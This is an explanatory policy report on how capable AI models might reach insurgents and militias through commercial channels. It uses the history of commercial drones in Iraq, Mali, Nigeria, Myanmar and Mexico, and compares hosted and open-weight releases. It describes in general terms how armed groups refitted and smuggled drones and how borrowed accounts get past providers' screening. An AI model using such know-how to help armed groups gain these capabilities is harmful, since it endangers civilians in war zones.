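# How capable AI models might diffuse into civil wars through commercial channels

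## Civil wars, commercial technology and the ways to obtain an AI model

A civil war is a sustained armed conflict inside a state, between its government and organised groups or among such groups. Armed groups are organised parties to a conflict that are not states, such as insurgent movements, separatist armies and militias. They get some of their equipment from governments that back them and some from ordinary markets. Small drones are the best-known recent example. According to *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025), 91 non-state actors had launched drone attacks by 2023, compared with six in 2018. Companies now offer artificial intelligence (AI) to the public too, and it could reach armed groups through similar commercial channels. A commercial channel is any route by which a civilian product, service or file reaches these groups, including resale and smuggling.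 How far and how fast AI spreads this way depends partly on the groups and partly on the form in which it arrives.

### How many civil wars there are, and who fights them

The usual source for counts is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research programme in Sweden. UCDP lists a conflict as "state-based" when a government fights another party over political power or territory and the fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. The newest annual summary, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), gives 65 such conflicts for 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states, and the other 57 were between a government and an armed group. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives the 2024 figure as 61.

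Not everyone would call all 57 conflicts civil wars, since the threshold of 25 deaths is low. Only 13 of the 65 conflicts reached 1,000 battle-related deaths, UCDP's threshold for a war, and one of those was the war between Russia and Ukraine. A strict count of civil wars involving a government therefore cannot exceed 12. UCDP separately lists fighting between organised groups with no government on either side, also with a threshold of 25 deaths. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports 75 of these conflicts in 2025, with about 14,500 deaths. Some are part of wider civil wars, but others, such as the fights between Mexican drug cartels, are not.

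Rustad, using the Uppsala data, places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries, while *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds armed conflict in 49 states. It counts only six interstate conflicts and describes most of the fighting as internal. Civil wars made up most of the conflicts in 2025 but a minority of the battle-related deaths, because the war between Russia and Ukraine alone caused about 62 per cent of those deaths, by Uppsala University's figures. Civil wars did far more harm to civilians. Deaths from one-sided violence, meaning deliberate attacks on civilians, rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, which Rustad attributes to Sudan.

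The best information on the groups themselves comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which surveys its field delegations every year. Bamber-Zryd (2025), in *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025*, reports more than 380 groups of humanitarian concern. A little over 130 are legally parties to an armed conflict; the total also includes groups that are violent without being at war. About 204 million people live in areas that the 380 groups control or contest. Half of the groups levy taxes, and 81 per cent of those that control or contest territory have done so for four years or more. Many therefore have an income and enough time in one place to learn new skills. Their arsenals are still mostly simple. Around 90 per cent use infantry weapons and explosives, about a third have vehicles such as tanks, and 12 per cent use aerial weapons such as drones. These figures reflect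 the impressions of aid workers in the field, and Bamber-Zryd cautions against reading them as an academic study.

Armed groups vary so widely that a forecast that treats them as one kind of customer will be wrong about most of them. Schwartz and colleagues describe the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, which received large military drones from the United Arab Emirates; the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, whom Rwanda supports; and a small team in Myanmar that builds drones in a cave with a 3-D printer, scavenged parts and advice from online chat rooms.

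### From access to routine use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others. It has four steps, which news reports tend to run together:

1. Access: the group can obtain the technology.
2. First use: someone in the group tries it on a real task.
3. Skilled use: the group gets good results repeatedly and has fitted the technology into the way it works.
4. Spread to other groups: outsiders learn from the group or copy it.

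A party to a war can stall at any stage of adopting a technology, whether access, first use or skilled use. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) gives the example of radar in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*. Germany entered the Second World War with the most advanced technology of any combatant but failed to use radar well because of rivalry between its services, resistance in the air force and a lack of workable doctrine. Britain had poorer equipment but built its whole air defence around it. Germany therefore stalled at first use, while Britain reached the skilled use that mattered in 1940.

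Methods can spread between groups directly or indirectly, a distinction the political scientist Michael Horowitz drew in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010). Diffusion is direct when members of one group train members of another, as Hezbollah trained Hamas operatives after Israel expelled them to Lebanon in 1992. It is indirect when a group learns of a method from afar and imitates it, as Hamas did with a tactic of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Indirect diffusion is much harder for a government to interrupt because it requires no contact between the groups.

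Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some organisations adopt a military innovation and others do not. In this theory, adoption depends on two requirements of the innovation. Financial intensity is the money and other resources it requires. Organisational capital is what an organisation needs besides equipment to change how it fights, chiefly doctrine, education and training. The more an innovation requires of either, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer actors adopt it. An innovation that also has civilian uses requires less money because civilian buyers have helped to pay for it.

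Horowitz used suicide bombing as his test case among armed groups. A much-cited estimate puts the cost of materials at about $150, but the tactic forces a group to recruit and train differently and to accept the loss of its own members. Horowitz examined terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006 and found that, among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt the tactic and the probability fell sharply with age. Old and capable organisations such as the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it in the short or medium term. He argues that years of operations leave a group with habits, specialists and internal hierarchies, and that people whose standing rests on the old methods resist new ones.

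Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, re-examined this example, corrected what they saw as flaws in the research design, and concluded that the case does not support the theory. They stress tactical incentives instead, arguing that groups adopt a method when they need it to overcome an enemy with better technology. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* argues that organisational capital is defined so loosely that an analyst can end up inferring it from success, in which case the theory explains nothing. The reviewer also objects to treating adoption as yes or no, since that would class the Swiss Guard with the Chinese army because both have rifles.

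These objections are fair. The theory cannot rank groups by their readiness for AI, and it leaves out how badly a group wants the technology. It still supports the more modest point that a low price does not guarantee adoption. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), for instance, reportedly tried to take up suicide attacks and failed. A group's adoption capacity is the money, skills and organisation it needs to use an obtainable technology well, and for AI the amount required surely varies by task. Drafting or translating a leaflet with a chatbot changes almost nothing about how a group works, but running its own models on its own machines requires technicians, electricity and commanders who trust the output.

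### Open and closed technologies

Cronin focuses on who supplies the technology. In a closed technological period, governments and scientific elites develop the important weapons in secret and at great expense. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. In an open period, companies and tinkerers develop the important technologies and sell them to anyone. Her example in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* is dynamite, a commercial product that she says helped give rise to modern terrorism in the late nineteenth century. In her terms, closed technologies "proliferate" from one state to the next, while open ones "diffuse" among professionals, hobbyists and ordinary consumers, who find uses the inventors never had in mind.

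Armed groups sometimes get hold of closed technologies. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, recalls the Afghan fighters who shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stinger missiles in 1986. But the Stinger came from government-driven development, and a group that wanted one generally needed a state to supply it. A state supplier can attach conditions or stop deliveries. Groups can get open technology without such a supplier, so the commercial channel deserves separate study. Brookings' 2022 commentary *Cascading chaos* similarly distinguishes between the AI that non-state actors can get commercially and the AI that states develop and export.

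Cronin lists machine learning and simple forms of AI among her open technologies and argues that people need not understand such tools to use them. Her argument is convincing about access and first use, but it fits less well with the history of radar, in which owning the device decided very little. AI also belongs partly to both of her categories, open and closed. It looks closed in that only a few companies have the computing power and data to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, but using the finished product takes only a phone. The form in which the developer releases the model is therefore what matters for an armed group.

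### Hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. It takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. Training produces a very long list of numbers called weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

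An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and set to work on a multi-step task. A chatbot asked about flights gives advice, while an agent can search for the flight, compare prices and fill in the booking form. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks.

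One of the two main ways developers release AI models is to host them on the provider's computers. Users open an account and send requests to the provider, which returns only the answers. The provider can therefore keep records of what users ask, block some requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and through later monitoring, so that the failure of one does not mean the failure of all. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an interim update to the series, calls this defence-in-depth. However, a provider can shut out only the armed groups it recognises, and a fighter with a borrowed or resold account looks much like any other customer.

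The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, alter and run on their own or rented computers, without sending anything back to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers and small companies benefit greatly from this, but notes that users can remove the safeguards more easily and that no one can recall the weights after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models have "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives priority to work that developers can do before publication, such as filtering the training data and testing how harmful a model becomes when someone deliberately retrains it, along with tools for tracing harmful models afterwards.

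*Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not yet occurred, but argues that this is poor evidence of safety. The two forms are also not perfectly distinct. A group that runs an open-weight model on rented computers still depends on the firm that rents them out. That firm can end the contract, though the group would keep the model file.

### A device, a service, a file and a skill

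An armed group can obtain AI as part of a device, as a service or as a file. Each form spreads differently and leaves the supplier with a different amount of control. Any of the three may require skills that the group lacks.

| What travels | Example | Cost of one more copy | What the supplier can do afterwards | What the group still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | A small drone | Manufacture and shipping | Refuse further sales and spare parts | Operators, repairs, replacements |
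| Service | A hosted model | Close to nothing | Monitor use, close the account | A working account and a connection |
| File | An open-weight model | Close to nothing | Nothing | A computer that can run it, and someone to set it up |
| Skill | Knowing how to use a tool under fire | A teacher's time | Stop teaching | Practice, and members who survive to pass it on |

Governments are most familiar with devices. These have to cross borders, and they wear out and get shot down, so a group needs a steady supply, and each shipment can be intercepted. A model file needs to arrive only once, after which people can copy it between laptops on a memory stick, even without an internet connection. But the file becomes outdated, and a group that relies on files has only the latest models that developers chose to publish, while a customer of a hosted service gets the newest model on the day of its release,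 for as long as the account lasts.

Skill spreads slowly because much of it is tacit knowledge, practical ability that is hard to write down and is learned mainly through training and experience. Horowitz gives the example of al-Qaeda, which already had money, weapons and committed members when it began to plan its first major attack of its own in the 1990s. Osama bin Laden still sent senior operatives to learn from Hezbollah, which had carried out such attacks before, despite deep theological differences between the two organisations. Kempkey and colleagues think this kind of learning still matters in the age of AI. They argue that people in war zones learn how to use a technology in real conditions and against an enemy who adapts, and that openly available AI does not provide this experience. They judge that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread from conflict zones so far.

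Most practical uses require several items in the table at once, and the scarcest limits how fast a group can progress. A group gets little use from a free model without a computer to run it on, or from a crate of drones without pilots. Unlike earlier commercial technologies, an AI model can do some of the teaching itself. It can answer follow-up questions, which a manual cannot, and suggest why a user's attempt failed. Some skills that once required a teacher may therefore spread through a file or a service. This seems most likely for work done at a keyboard, such as writing software or translating documents, and least likely for what fighters learn by doing it together under fire.

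## How commercial drones reached insurgents and militias

Small drones have already gone from shops to routine use in civil wars, so their history shows how long each step can take. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI, which now has about 70 per cent of the world market, released the Phantom, a four-rotor drone with a video camera, for $629. The autopilot handled most of the flying and could hold the aircraft still in a wind, so buyers could film from the air almost immediately. By August 2014 the Islamic State, the jihadist organisation then overrunning large parts of Syria and Iraq, was releasing its own drone footage before it captured Tabqa Air Base in Syria. Two years later it could launch more than 70 drones within 24 hours.

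### From the shop to the front line: the Islamic State

Before 2014, most armed groups with working drones had government backing. Iran shared its technology with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and Hamas also drew on its ties to Iran. The Islamic State had no such sponsor, so it bought consumer drones and components from commercial suppliers. It used legitimate businesses as fronts for the purchases and shipping, so a supplier would have seen little more than an order from a small company.

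Smugglers often move goods bought abroad over the last stretch into the war zone. In September 2024, for example, security forces in Puntland, a region in northern Somalia, arrested seven men who were moving commercial drones through the port of Bosaso. Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, reports that the drones had already been modified to carry explosives. They probably came from the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, and were on their way to al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia. Groups can also take drones from the armies they fight instead of buying them. Al-Shabaab and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the Islamic State's branch around Lake Chad, have both done so.

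Armed groups must refit camera drones before using them as weapons. The Islamic State did this with crude engineering, but it organised the work well. It put the whole programme under a central Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development and gave the drones to one formation, the Al-Bara' bin Malik Brigade. The committee standardised the munitions so that crews in different places could use the same ones. Commanders used live video to follow attacks and correct artillery fire, and the propaganda department used the same footage to recruit. In the terms of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the programme needed little money but a good deal of organisational capital.

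The programme reached its height in Mosul, the Iraqi city that the group held until 2017. According to European Security & Defence (2025), the group flew more than 300 drone missions in the battle for the city. On one day in 2016, it used over 70 drones, many of them armed, and almost stopped the Iraqi advance. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said the group had tactical superiority in the air over Mosul. But the drones caused more alarm and delay than serious damage, and American jamming eventually countered most of them. Still, a group with no aircraft factory was able to slow a national army backed by the United States, using products from the consumer market.

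The Islamic State's success with drones also depended on Mosul. Haugstvedt (2024) compiled drone attacks by violent non-state actors from databases and news reports, and found more in 2017 than in any other year until 2023. Almost all of the 2017 peak came from the defence of Mosul. Dass notes that uncontested territory gave the Islamic State space to experiment, and he sees the same advantage today in the strongholds of several African groups.

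### Long plateaus and short bursts

One reading of this history applies punctuated equilibrium, the idea from evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. On this account, the first plateau lasted from the 1990s to 2014. Armed groups experimented and plotted, but only a few with state sponsors flew drones effectively. The Islamic State brought rapid change between 2014 and 2018. During a second plateau, which lasted until 2024, other groups copied its methods and added little of their own, except for the Houthis, who had Iranian help. The account, from 2025, ends with a forecast that the war in Ukraine will set off another burst of change among armed groups because it has produced so many advances in the number, speed and range of drones, along with early forms of automatic targeting.

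The record partly supports the idea of a plateau. Haugstvedt's annual totals stayed below the 2017 peak for five years, but the number of non-state users rose about fifteenfold between 2018 and 2023. Although methods may have stopped advancing in those years, the technology was spreading fast, and dozens of groups were going through steps that the Islamic State had already completed. "Plateau" is therefore a misleading description of diffusion in this period.

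The forecast of a new burst has done fairly well, though part of that burst was already visible when the account appeared. In Syria, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew the Assad government, had used FPV drones in its autumn 2024 offensive. An FPV drone is a small, fast drone that the pilot steers through a live video feed, and armed groups and armies often use it as a one-way weapon. Later events are a better test. Islamic State branches in Somalia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, carried out armed drone attacks in the first half of 2025, according to Dass. The Sahel attack, at Eknewan in Niger, was part of an assault that killed 64 soldiers. In late October 2025, ISWAP launched four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces, and Solano (2026) writes in *Drone Terror Rising* that armed drones played a key role in them.

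Other groups did not take part in the burst. Al-Shabaab used drones to coordinate and film an assault on an American base in Kenya in January 2020, and it has since recruited engineers and begun to print components. As of October 2025, however, Dass had found no armed drone attack by the group. The idea of plateaus and bursts describes armed groups in the aggregate and does not predict which group will advance next.

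Dass proposes that most groups first use drones for filming and reconnaissance, experiment for a while and then move on to attacks, so passive use may be an early sign of armed use. ISWAP fits this sequence well, since it used drones for reconnaissance from 2020 and carried out its first armed drone attack in December 2024. But the sequence sets no time limit. On this account, Al-Shabaab has been close to arming its drones for almost six years, and the sequence gives no basis for concluding that it never will.

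### Mali's separatists and jihadists

Mali allows a rough comparison because two armed groups in the same war began using armed drones within a year of each other, and only one had a known teacher. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg-led separatist movement in the north, and Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. The two were rivals before they became allies. Both fight Mali's military government and the Russian forces that support it, first the Wagner mercenary group and later its replacement, Africa Corps.

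*African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, Reuters, 2026) gives the most complete account. Armed FPV drones spread through the war in Ukraine in 2023. That year, Ukrainians taught Malian separatists to use drones in a 30-day course outside Mali, according to Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, spokesman for the separatist FLA. About ten months later, in July 2024, a drone team called Unit 6 carried out the separatists' first one-way drone attacks, against Russian and Malian troops at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border.

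JNIM had started using armed drones before the separatists, but with less success. In September 2023, at about the time of the separatists' course, one of its quadcopters dropped two explosive devices on a rival militia in the Mopti region of central Mali. Neither exploded, and nobody was hurt. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records political violence around the world, counts 235 drone attacks by JNIM, the FLA and the FLA's predecessors across four countries from 2023 to mid-November 2026. JNIM carried out 187 of them and the separatists 48. ISWAP, whose war is mainly in Nigeria, has used attack drones 15 times since 2024. Most of JNIM's attacks have been bomb drops, but analysts told Reuters that it used one-way strikes much more in 2026, about two years after the FLA began using them.

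These totals are far above Dass's October 2025 figures of at least 17 armed attacks by JNIM and at least 12 by the separatists. Thirteen months of fighting separate the two sets of figures, and a monitoring organisation with its own researchers will find incidents that a single analyst misses. Growth and better recording both contributed to the difference, but nobody can work out how much each contributed from the published totals. Comparisons between the groups should use only the ACLED series.

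The drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Reuters could not establish where the groups got them, but experts said the groups bought ordinary commercial models, which smugglers took into the desert and other people refitted for war. Dass lists several DJI models among JNIM's drones. He also found that the separatists had drones piloted through a fibre-optic cable, a type first used in Ukraine.

By 2026 both groups were fighting with drones. On 25 April they attacked several Malian cities together and recaptured Kidal, the northern town that the army had held since late 2023 (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Africa Defense Forum's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026) says that drone attacks on the government positions at Anéfis and Aguelhok came first. The Russians then began flying FPV drones against the rebels, so the method spread from armed groups to a state's forces. In September JNIM used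 drones to open an ambush on a Russian convoy near Niono, far from the FLA's territory.

How much Ukraine contributed to this is disputed. *Le Monde* reported in August 2024 that Ukrainians were training Malian rebels to operate drones (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian special services train Mali rebels to operate drones, media reports*). Two months later it alleged that Ukraine was also supplying drones, and the Ukrainian foreign ministry called the claims false (Jamestown Foundation, *Ukraine Targets Russian Forces in Sahel*). AFP's *From Donbas to the desert* (2025) found Tuareg fighters using explosive drones and inflatable decoy vehicles, another tactic they had learnt from Ukrainian intelligence. Kottasová's *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (CNN, 2026) reported that some 15 Ukrainian specialists were working in northern Mali. One of the Ukrainians said they had helped to take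 Kidal, but the FLA told Reuters that no Ukrainians had been directly involved in its operations.

Each side has a reason to slant its account. The FLA, a separatist movement, wants to be seen as winning without outside help, while Ukrainian operators want to show that they can hurt Russia anywhere. The training course is the best-supported part of the story, because the FLA confirms it despite its interest in appearing self-reliant.

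### A workshop in Myanmar and a cartel unit in Mexico

In Myanmar, the resistance groups that took up arms after the military coup of February 2021 went furthest towards making their own drones. The people in the cave workshop that Schwartz and colleagues describe learnt from strangers online, so they needed neither a patron nor a visiting instructor. HTS had larger production sites in the Syrian province of Idlib, where it printed some parts and brought in others through clandestine supply chains. Makers in both places still depended on the market, but they bought components instead of finished drones, and components are harder for a seller to recognise as military goods.

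It is hard to say how much the Myanmar groups have achieved with their drones. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) attributes 30 per cent of all deaths from drone strikes between 2018 and 2025 to Sudan, Myanmar and Syria together, and concludes that drones tend to kill more people per strike in civil wars than in Ukraine. The figure shows that drones matter in Myanmar's war, but it covers everyone who flew armed drones in those countries, including the armed forces, so it doesn't show which side gained from them.

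The Jalisco New Generation Cartel in Mexico also uses drones, though it is a wealthy criminal business with no political programme. Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) reports that the cartel has a unit called *Operadores Droneros* (drone operators), which watches and attacks rival groups in the states of Michoacán and Jalisco. Mexican media said that the authorities were dismantling up to eight explosive-carrying drones a day in Michoacán alone. Most definitions of a civil war exclude the cartel's wars, but it buys from the same consumer market as insurgents and militias.

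Groups as different as a caliphate, a Tuareg separatist movement, a Syrian Islamist group and a Mexican cartel have all set up special units for drones. HTS, the Syrian group, called its unit the Al-Shaheen Brigade. The groups probably did this because good pilots and technicians are scarce and more useful when kept together. This scarcity also means that a group can lose much of its skill when one person leaves. Dass reports that Colonel Hussein Ghulam, who had links to the Tuareg separatists' drone operations, joined JNIM in mid-2024, and that JNIM's drone activity then increased.

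### Drones from states, and teachers from anywhere

Groups with a state sponsor got drones earlier, and theirs were better. Hezbollah flew a drone, probably a variant of an Iranian model, over northern Israel in 2004, nine years before the Phantom went on sale. With Iranian designs, technical help and training, the Houthis went from short-range weapons to long-range drones by 2018. A United Nations panel estimated that one of these could fly 1,500 kilometres. A consumer quadcopter can go a few tens of kilometres at best, so it can threaten a base or a convoy but can't reach a distant capital unless someone carries it most of the way.

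Even the Houthis' state-supplied drones contain components from the world market, so a single drone can combine state supply and commercial purchase. A group that relies on one state for its drones is also vulnerable if that state becomes preoccupied elsewhere, whereas a group that buys its drones in shops has weaker weapons but many more suppliers. The large drones that the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan received came from one patron. When the war with Iran preoccupied the Gulf states in 2026, arms flights from the United Arab Emirates to the region slowed. The Institute for Economics & Peace reads the slowdown as evidence that state support is vulnerable to shocks elsewhere.

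Teachers matter in both kinds of programme, and their effect is easiest to see in Nigeria. ISWAP had used drones for reconnaissance since 2020 and probably began experimenting with armed ones in 2022 or 2023, but had not attacked with them. According to a United Nations report that Dass cites, 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to help the group acquire, assemble and deploy drones. ISWAP carried out its first armed drone attack that December, using four drones. Given the timing, the trainers likely supplied what the group had lacked. But ISWAP did not become a heavy user, carrying out 15 attacks in about two years.

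In Syria, teachers probably mattered less. Reports in late 2024 said that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 150 FPV drones and some 20 experienced operators to help against Assad, Russia's ally. By then HTS had copied the Islamic State's methods, built its own production sites and formed a specialised brigade. Twenty operators could improve such a programme, but they could hardly have created it. Sergey Eledinov makes a similar argument about Mali in *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (allAfrica, 2026). He maintains that 15 specialists cannot raise the general level of training among the fighters or change the character of the war, and he credits the capture of Kidal to the FLA and JNIM themselves, whatever help they had.

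Eledinov is right about the war as a whole but perhaps too dismissive about drones, which depend on a few skilled people rather than the general level of the fighters. JNIM is a better argument against giving trainers too much weight. It has carried out almost four times as many attacks as the separatists, although nobody has shown that outsiders trained it. Reuters could not determine whether any of the Ukrainian instruction reached JNIM through its ally. Ghulam may have brought some of it, but only after JNIM had attempted its first attack. These few cases suggest that trainers help a group get past its early failures and carry out its first effective attack sooner. How often the group attacks afterwards depends more on its size, its supply of drones and how much it wants to use them.

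### How many armed groups have used drones

Two figures for the spread of drones among armed groups are easily mistaken for parts of one series. *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*, an article on the Institute for Economics & Peace's website Vision of Humanity, reports that the number of non-state groups using drones rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using them rose from 16 to 40. The *Global Peace Index 2026* reports that 565 different armed groups carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. Because the second figure is a total for the whole period, comparing it with the 91 groups in 2023 would wrongly suggest that the number of insurgent and criminal drone users grew sixfold in two years.

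Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* explains that the 565 "armed groups" recorded as having attacked with drones include militaries as well as non-state actors and criminal networks. The figure is easy to mistake for a count of non-state groups because another article on the site, *Record Conflicts Drive Peace to Historic Low as AI Warfare Surges*, mentions it as proof that drones have spread beyond nation-states. It is also a running total over eight years, so it includes groups that have since dissolved or stopped using drones. It is therefore not comparable with the index's chart of users in each single year, which separates states from non-state groups and has a scale marked only up to 200.

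The Red Cross survey is a rough check on this estimate. In it, 12 per cent of groups had aerial weapons, which is about 45 groups, or half of the 91, though the survey uses its own list of groups. Probably about a hundred armed groups outside government now attack with drones in a given year, but the true figure could be half or twice that.

Counts of attacks need the same care. The *Global Peace Index 2026* reports 364 drone strike events in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025, both from ACLED data. But the war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five strikes since 2018, so the 115-fold increase is weak evidence about civil wars. Counts that exclude attacks by states are much smaller. TRENDS Research and Advisory's *Drones in the Hands of Non-State Actors* reports 265 attacks by non-state actors in 2023, the peak year, and places 91.3 per cent of attacks in the Middle East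 and North Africa. If that share holds for 2023, the report counted only about 23 attacks in the rest of the world, including Myanmar and Mexico, which is hard to believe given the reports from Michoacán. Such datasets depend on news coverage, so they are probably more reliable for trends in well-covered wars than for the global total.

### How long each step took

The table gives the dates for six groups, counting from 2013, when the Phantom went on sale. Armed use counts as routine once a group regularly attacks with drones as part of its wider operations. JNIM and the separatists may have flown camera drones before the dates shown, so their rows start with armed use.

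| Group | First dated use | First armed attack | Routine armed use | Market release to first dated use | First dated use to routine armed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | August 2014, reconnaissance | By 2016 | Late 2016, at Mosul | About 1 year | About 2 years |
| Al-Shabaab | January 2020, filming and coordinating an assault | None by October 2025 | Not reached by October 2025 | About 7 years | More than 5 years |
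| ISWAP | 2020, reconnaissance | December 2024 | Doubtful: 15 attacks by November 2026 | About 7 years | 6 years or more |
| Islamic State in the Sahel | August 2022, guiding an assault | May 2025 | Unclear | About 9 years | Unclear |
| JNIM | September 2023, failed attack | September 2023 | By October 2025 | About 10 years | About 2 years |
| Mali's separatists | July 2024, one-way attacks | July 2024 | By April 2026 | About 11 years | Under 2 years |

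The long intervals before first use partly reflect the groups' own histories. JNIM, for instance, formed only in 2017. The separatists' interval was 11 years, but they were using armed FPV drones about a year after these had spread in Ukraine. A proven method that came with someone to teach it spread far more quickly than the product alone had.

Three groups took about two years to go from first use to routine armed use, but two years is not a reliable norm. ISWAP and al-Shabaab were slower even though they had working drones, and groups that tried a drone once and gave up rarely appear in the record. For AI models, the time before first use could be much shorter, because nobody has to carry an account or a file across a border. The time from first use to routine use is less likely to shrink for that reason alone, since the slower groups already had the equipment.

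## What sellers and governments did to keep drones and satellite internet from armed groups

As drones spread, sellers and governments tried to interrupt the supply to armed groups, and they later tried the same with satellite internet. A manufacturer can build limits into the device, a seller or a government can restrict sales, and the operator of a service can cut off a customer. None of these measures kept a determined armed group from the technology for long, but some delayed access or raised the price, and some left records that helped investigators. That may be enough to justify a control that does little harm, but the controls on satellite internet did a lot of harm, much of it to civilians.

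### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI's drones carried geofencing software, which compares the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. According to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside one of the strictest zones could not take off, and a drone that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered. In other zones, the pilot only saw a warning. DJI drew most of the zones around places such as airports, prisons and military bases.

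In late February 2017 DJI quietly added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, including many areas where the Islamic State was fighting. Its maps labelled the zones only as "special areas", and a spokeswoman, Barbara Stelzner, did not say whether anyone had asked for them (Vice News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*). The wider press noticed two months later, after specialists in drone threats had spotted the change (Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists*, 2017).

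Stelzner said that DJI's geofencing existed to advise pilots and was never meant to enforce laws, although journalists took the zones to be a measure against the Islamic State. Adam Lisberg, DJI's communications director for North America, made the same point in Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?* and conceded that people could find ways to defeat the system, which was "not designed to be undefeatable". DJI did not want an arms race with anyone who might misuse its products.

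The record of attacks does not show how much difference DJI's no-fly zones made. DJI introduced them in the middle of the battle for Mosul, and attacks still peaked that year. Attacks then fell, but the Islamic State had lost the city and American forces were jamming its drones, so the zones account for little of the decline. They probably stopped some inexperienced pilots and delayed others. DJI played no part in a drone's flights after selling it, so the company could not see whether the zones were working or respond when they failed.

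Still, the zones caused little trouble for lawful users or for DJI. Journalists and others with lawful reasons to fly in Iraq or Syria could apply for an exemption, which DJI's staff considered one by one, sometimes over several days. Lisberg said that geofencing had lost the company some customers. Even a small delay to the Islamic State would justify that much trouble. A more serious objection is that the zones set a precedent that a government or a business could use to press the manufacturer to block flights over a protest or a factory farm. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, pointed out that geofencing also moves the decision to break a rule from the owner to the manufacturer.

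DJI had adopted geofencing voluntarily and could also remove it. In January 2025 it stopped blocking flights over American airports and military bases and began showing warnings that a pilot can dismiss. That decision concerned the United States and is weak evidence about DJI's policy in Iraq or Syria, but it shows that a seller can drop a voluntary control whenever it chooses. Geofencing has also come to cover a smaller share of armed groups' drones as their equipment has changed. It depends on the manufacturer's software, which comes with a consumer quadcopter but need not be in an FPV drone that a workshop in Myanmar assembles from separate parts.

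### Stopping sales and licensing exports

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DJI announced on 26 April 2022 that it would "temporarily suspend all business activities in Russia and Ukraine" while it reviewed its legal obligations (DJI, 2022). *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes the company as saying that it abhorred any use of its drones to cause harm. A month earlier, Kyiv had asked DJI to ground the drones that Russia's army was flying. A spokesperson would not give a specific reason for the suspension but mentioned China's Export Control Law, according to Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022).

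The suspension ended DJI's own business in two countries, but shops elsewhere kept selling the same models to volunteers and traders, and both armies went on to use thousands of DJI drones. At most, the suspension lengthened the supply route and added a middleman's margin to the price. An armed group has less money than an army, but it needs far fewer drones, and a small order is easier to hide among ordinary customers' orders.

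The Chinese government then introduced rules for the whole industry. From 1 September 2023, exporters needed a licence for drones above certain performance thresholds and for some engines, sensors and radio equipment. The government also placed temporary export controls on some consumer drones and banned exporters from selling any civilian drone for military use. A year later it dropped the temporary controls but widened the ban. Exporters may not ship a civilian drone, even one that is not on the control list, if they know or should know that the buyer wants it for military purposes, terrorism or weapons proliferation.

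The export rule formally covers the cheap quadcopters that insurgents buy, but whether it applies depends on what the exporter knows. An exporter who sells to a wholesaler in a third country may know nothing about the final user. The Islamic State's front companies had exploited the same ignorance years earlier.

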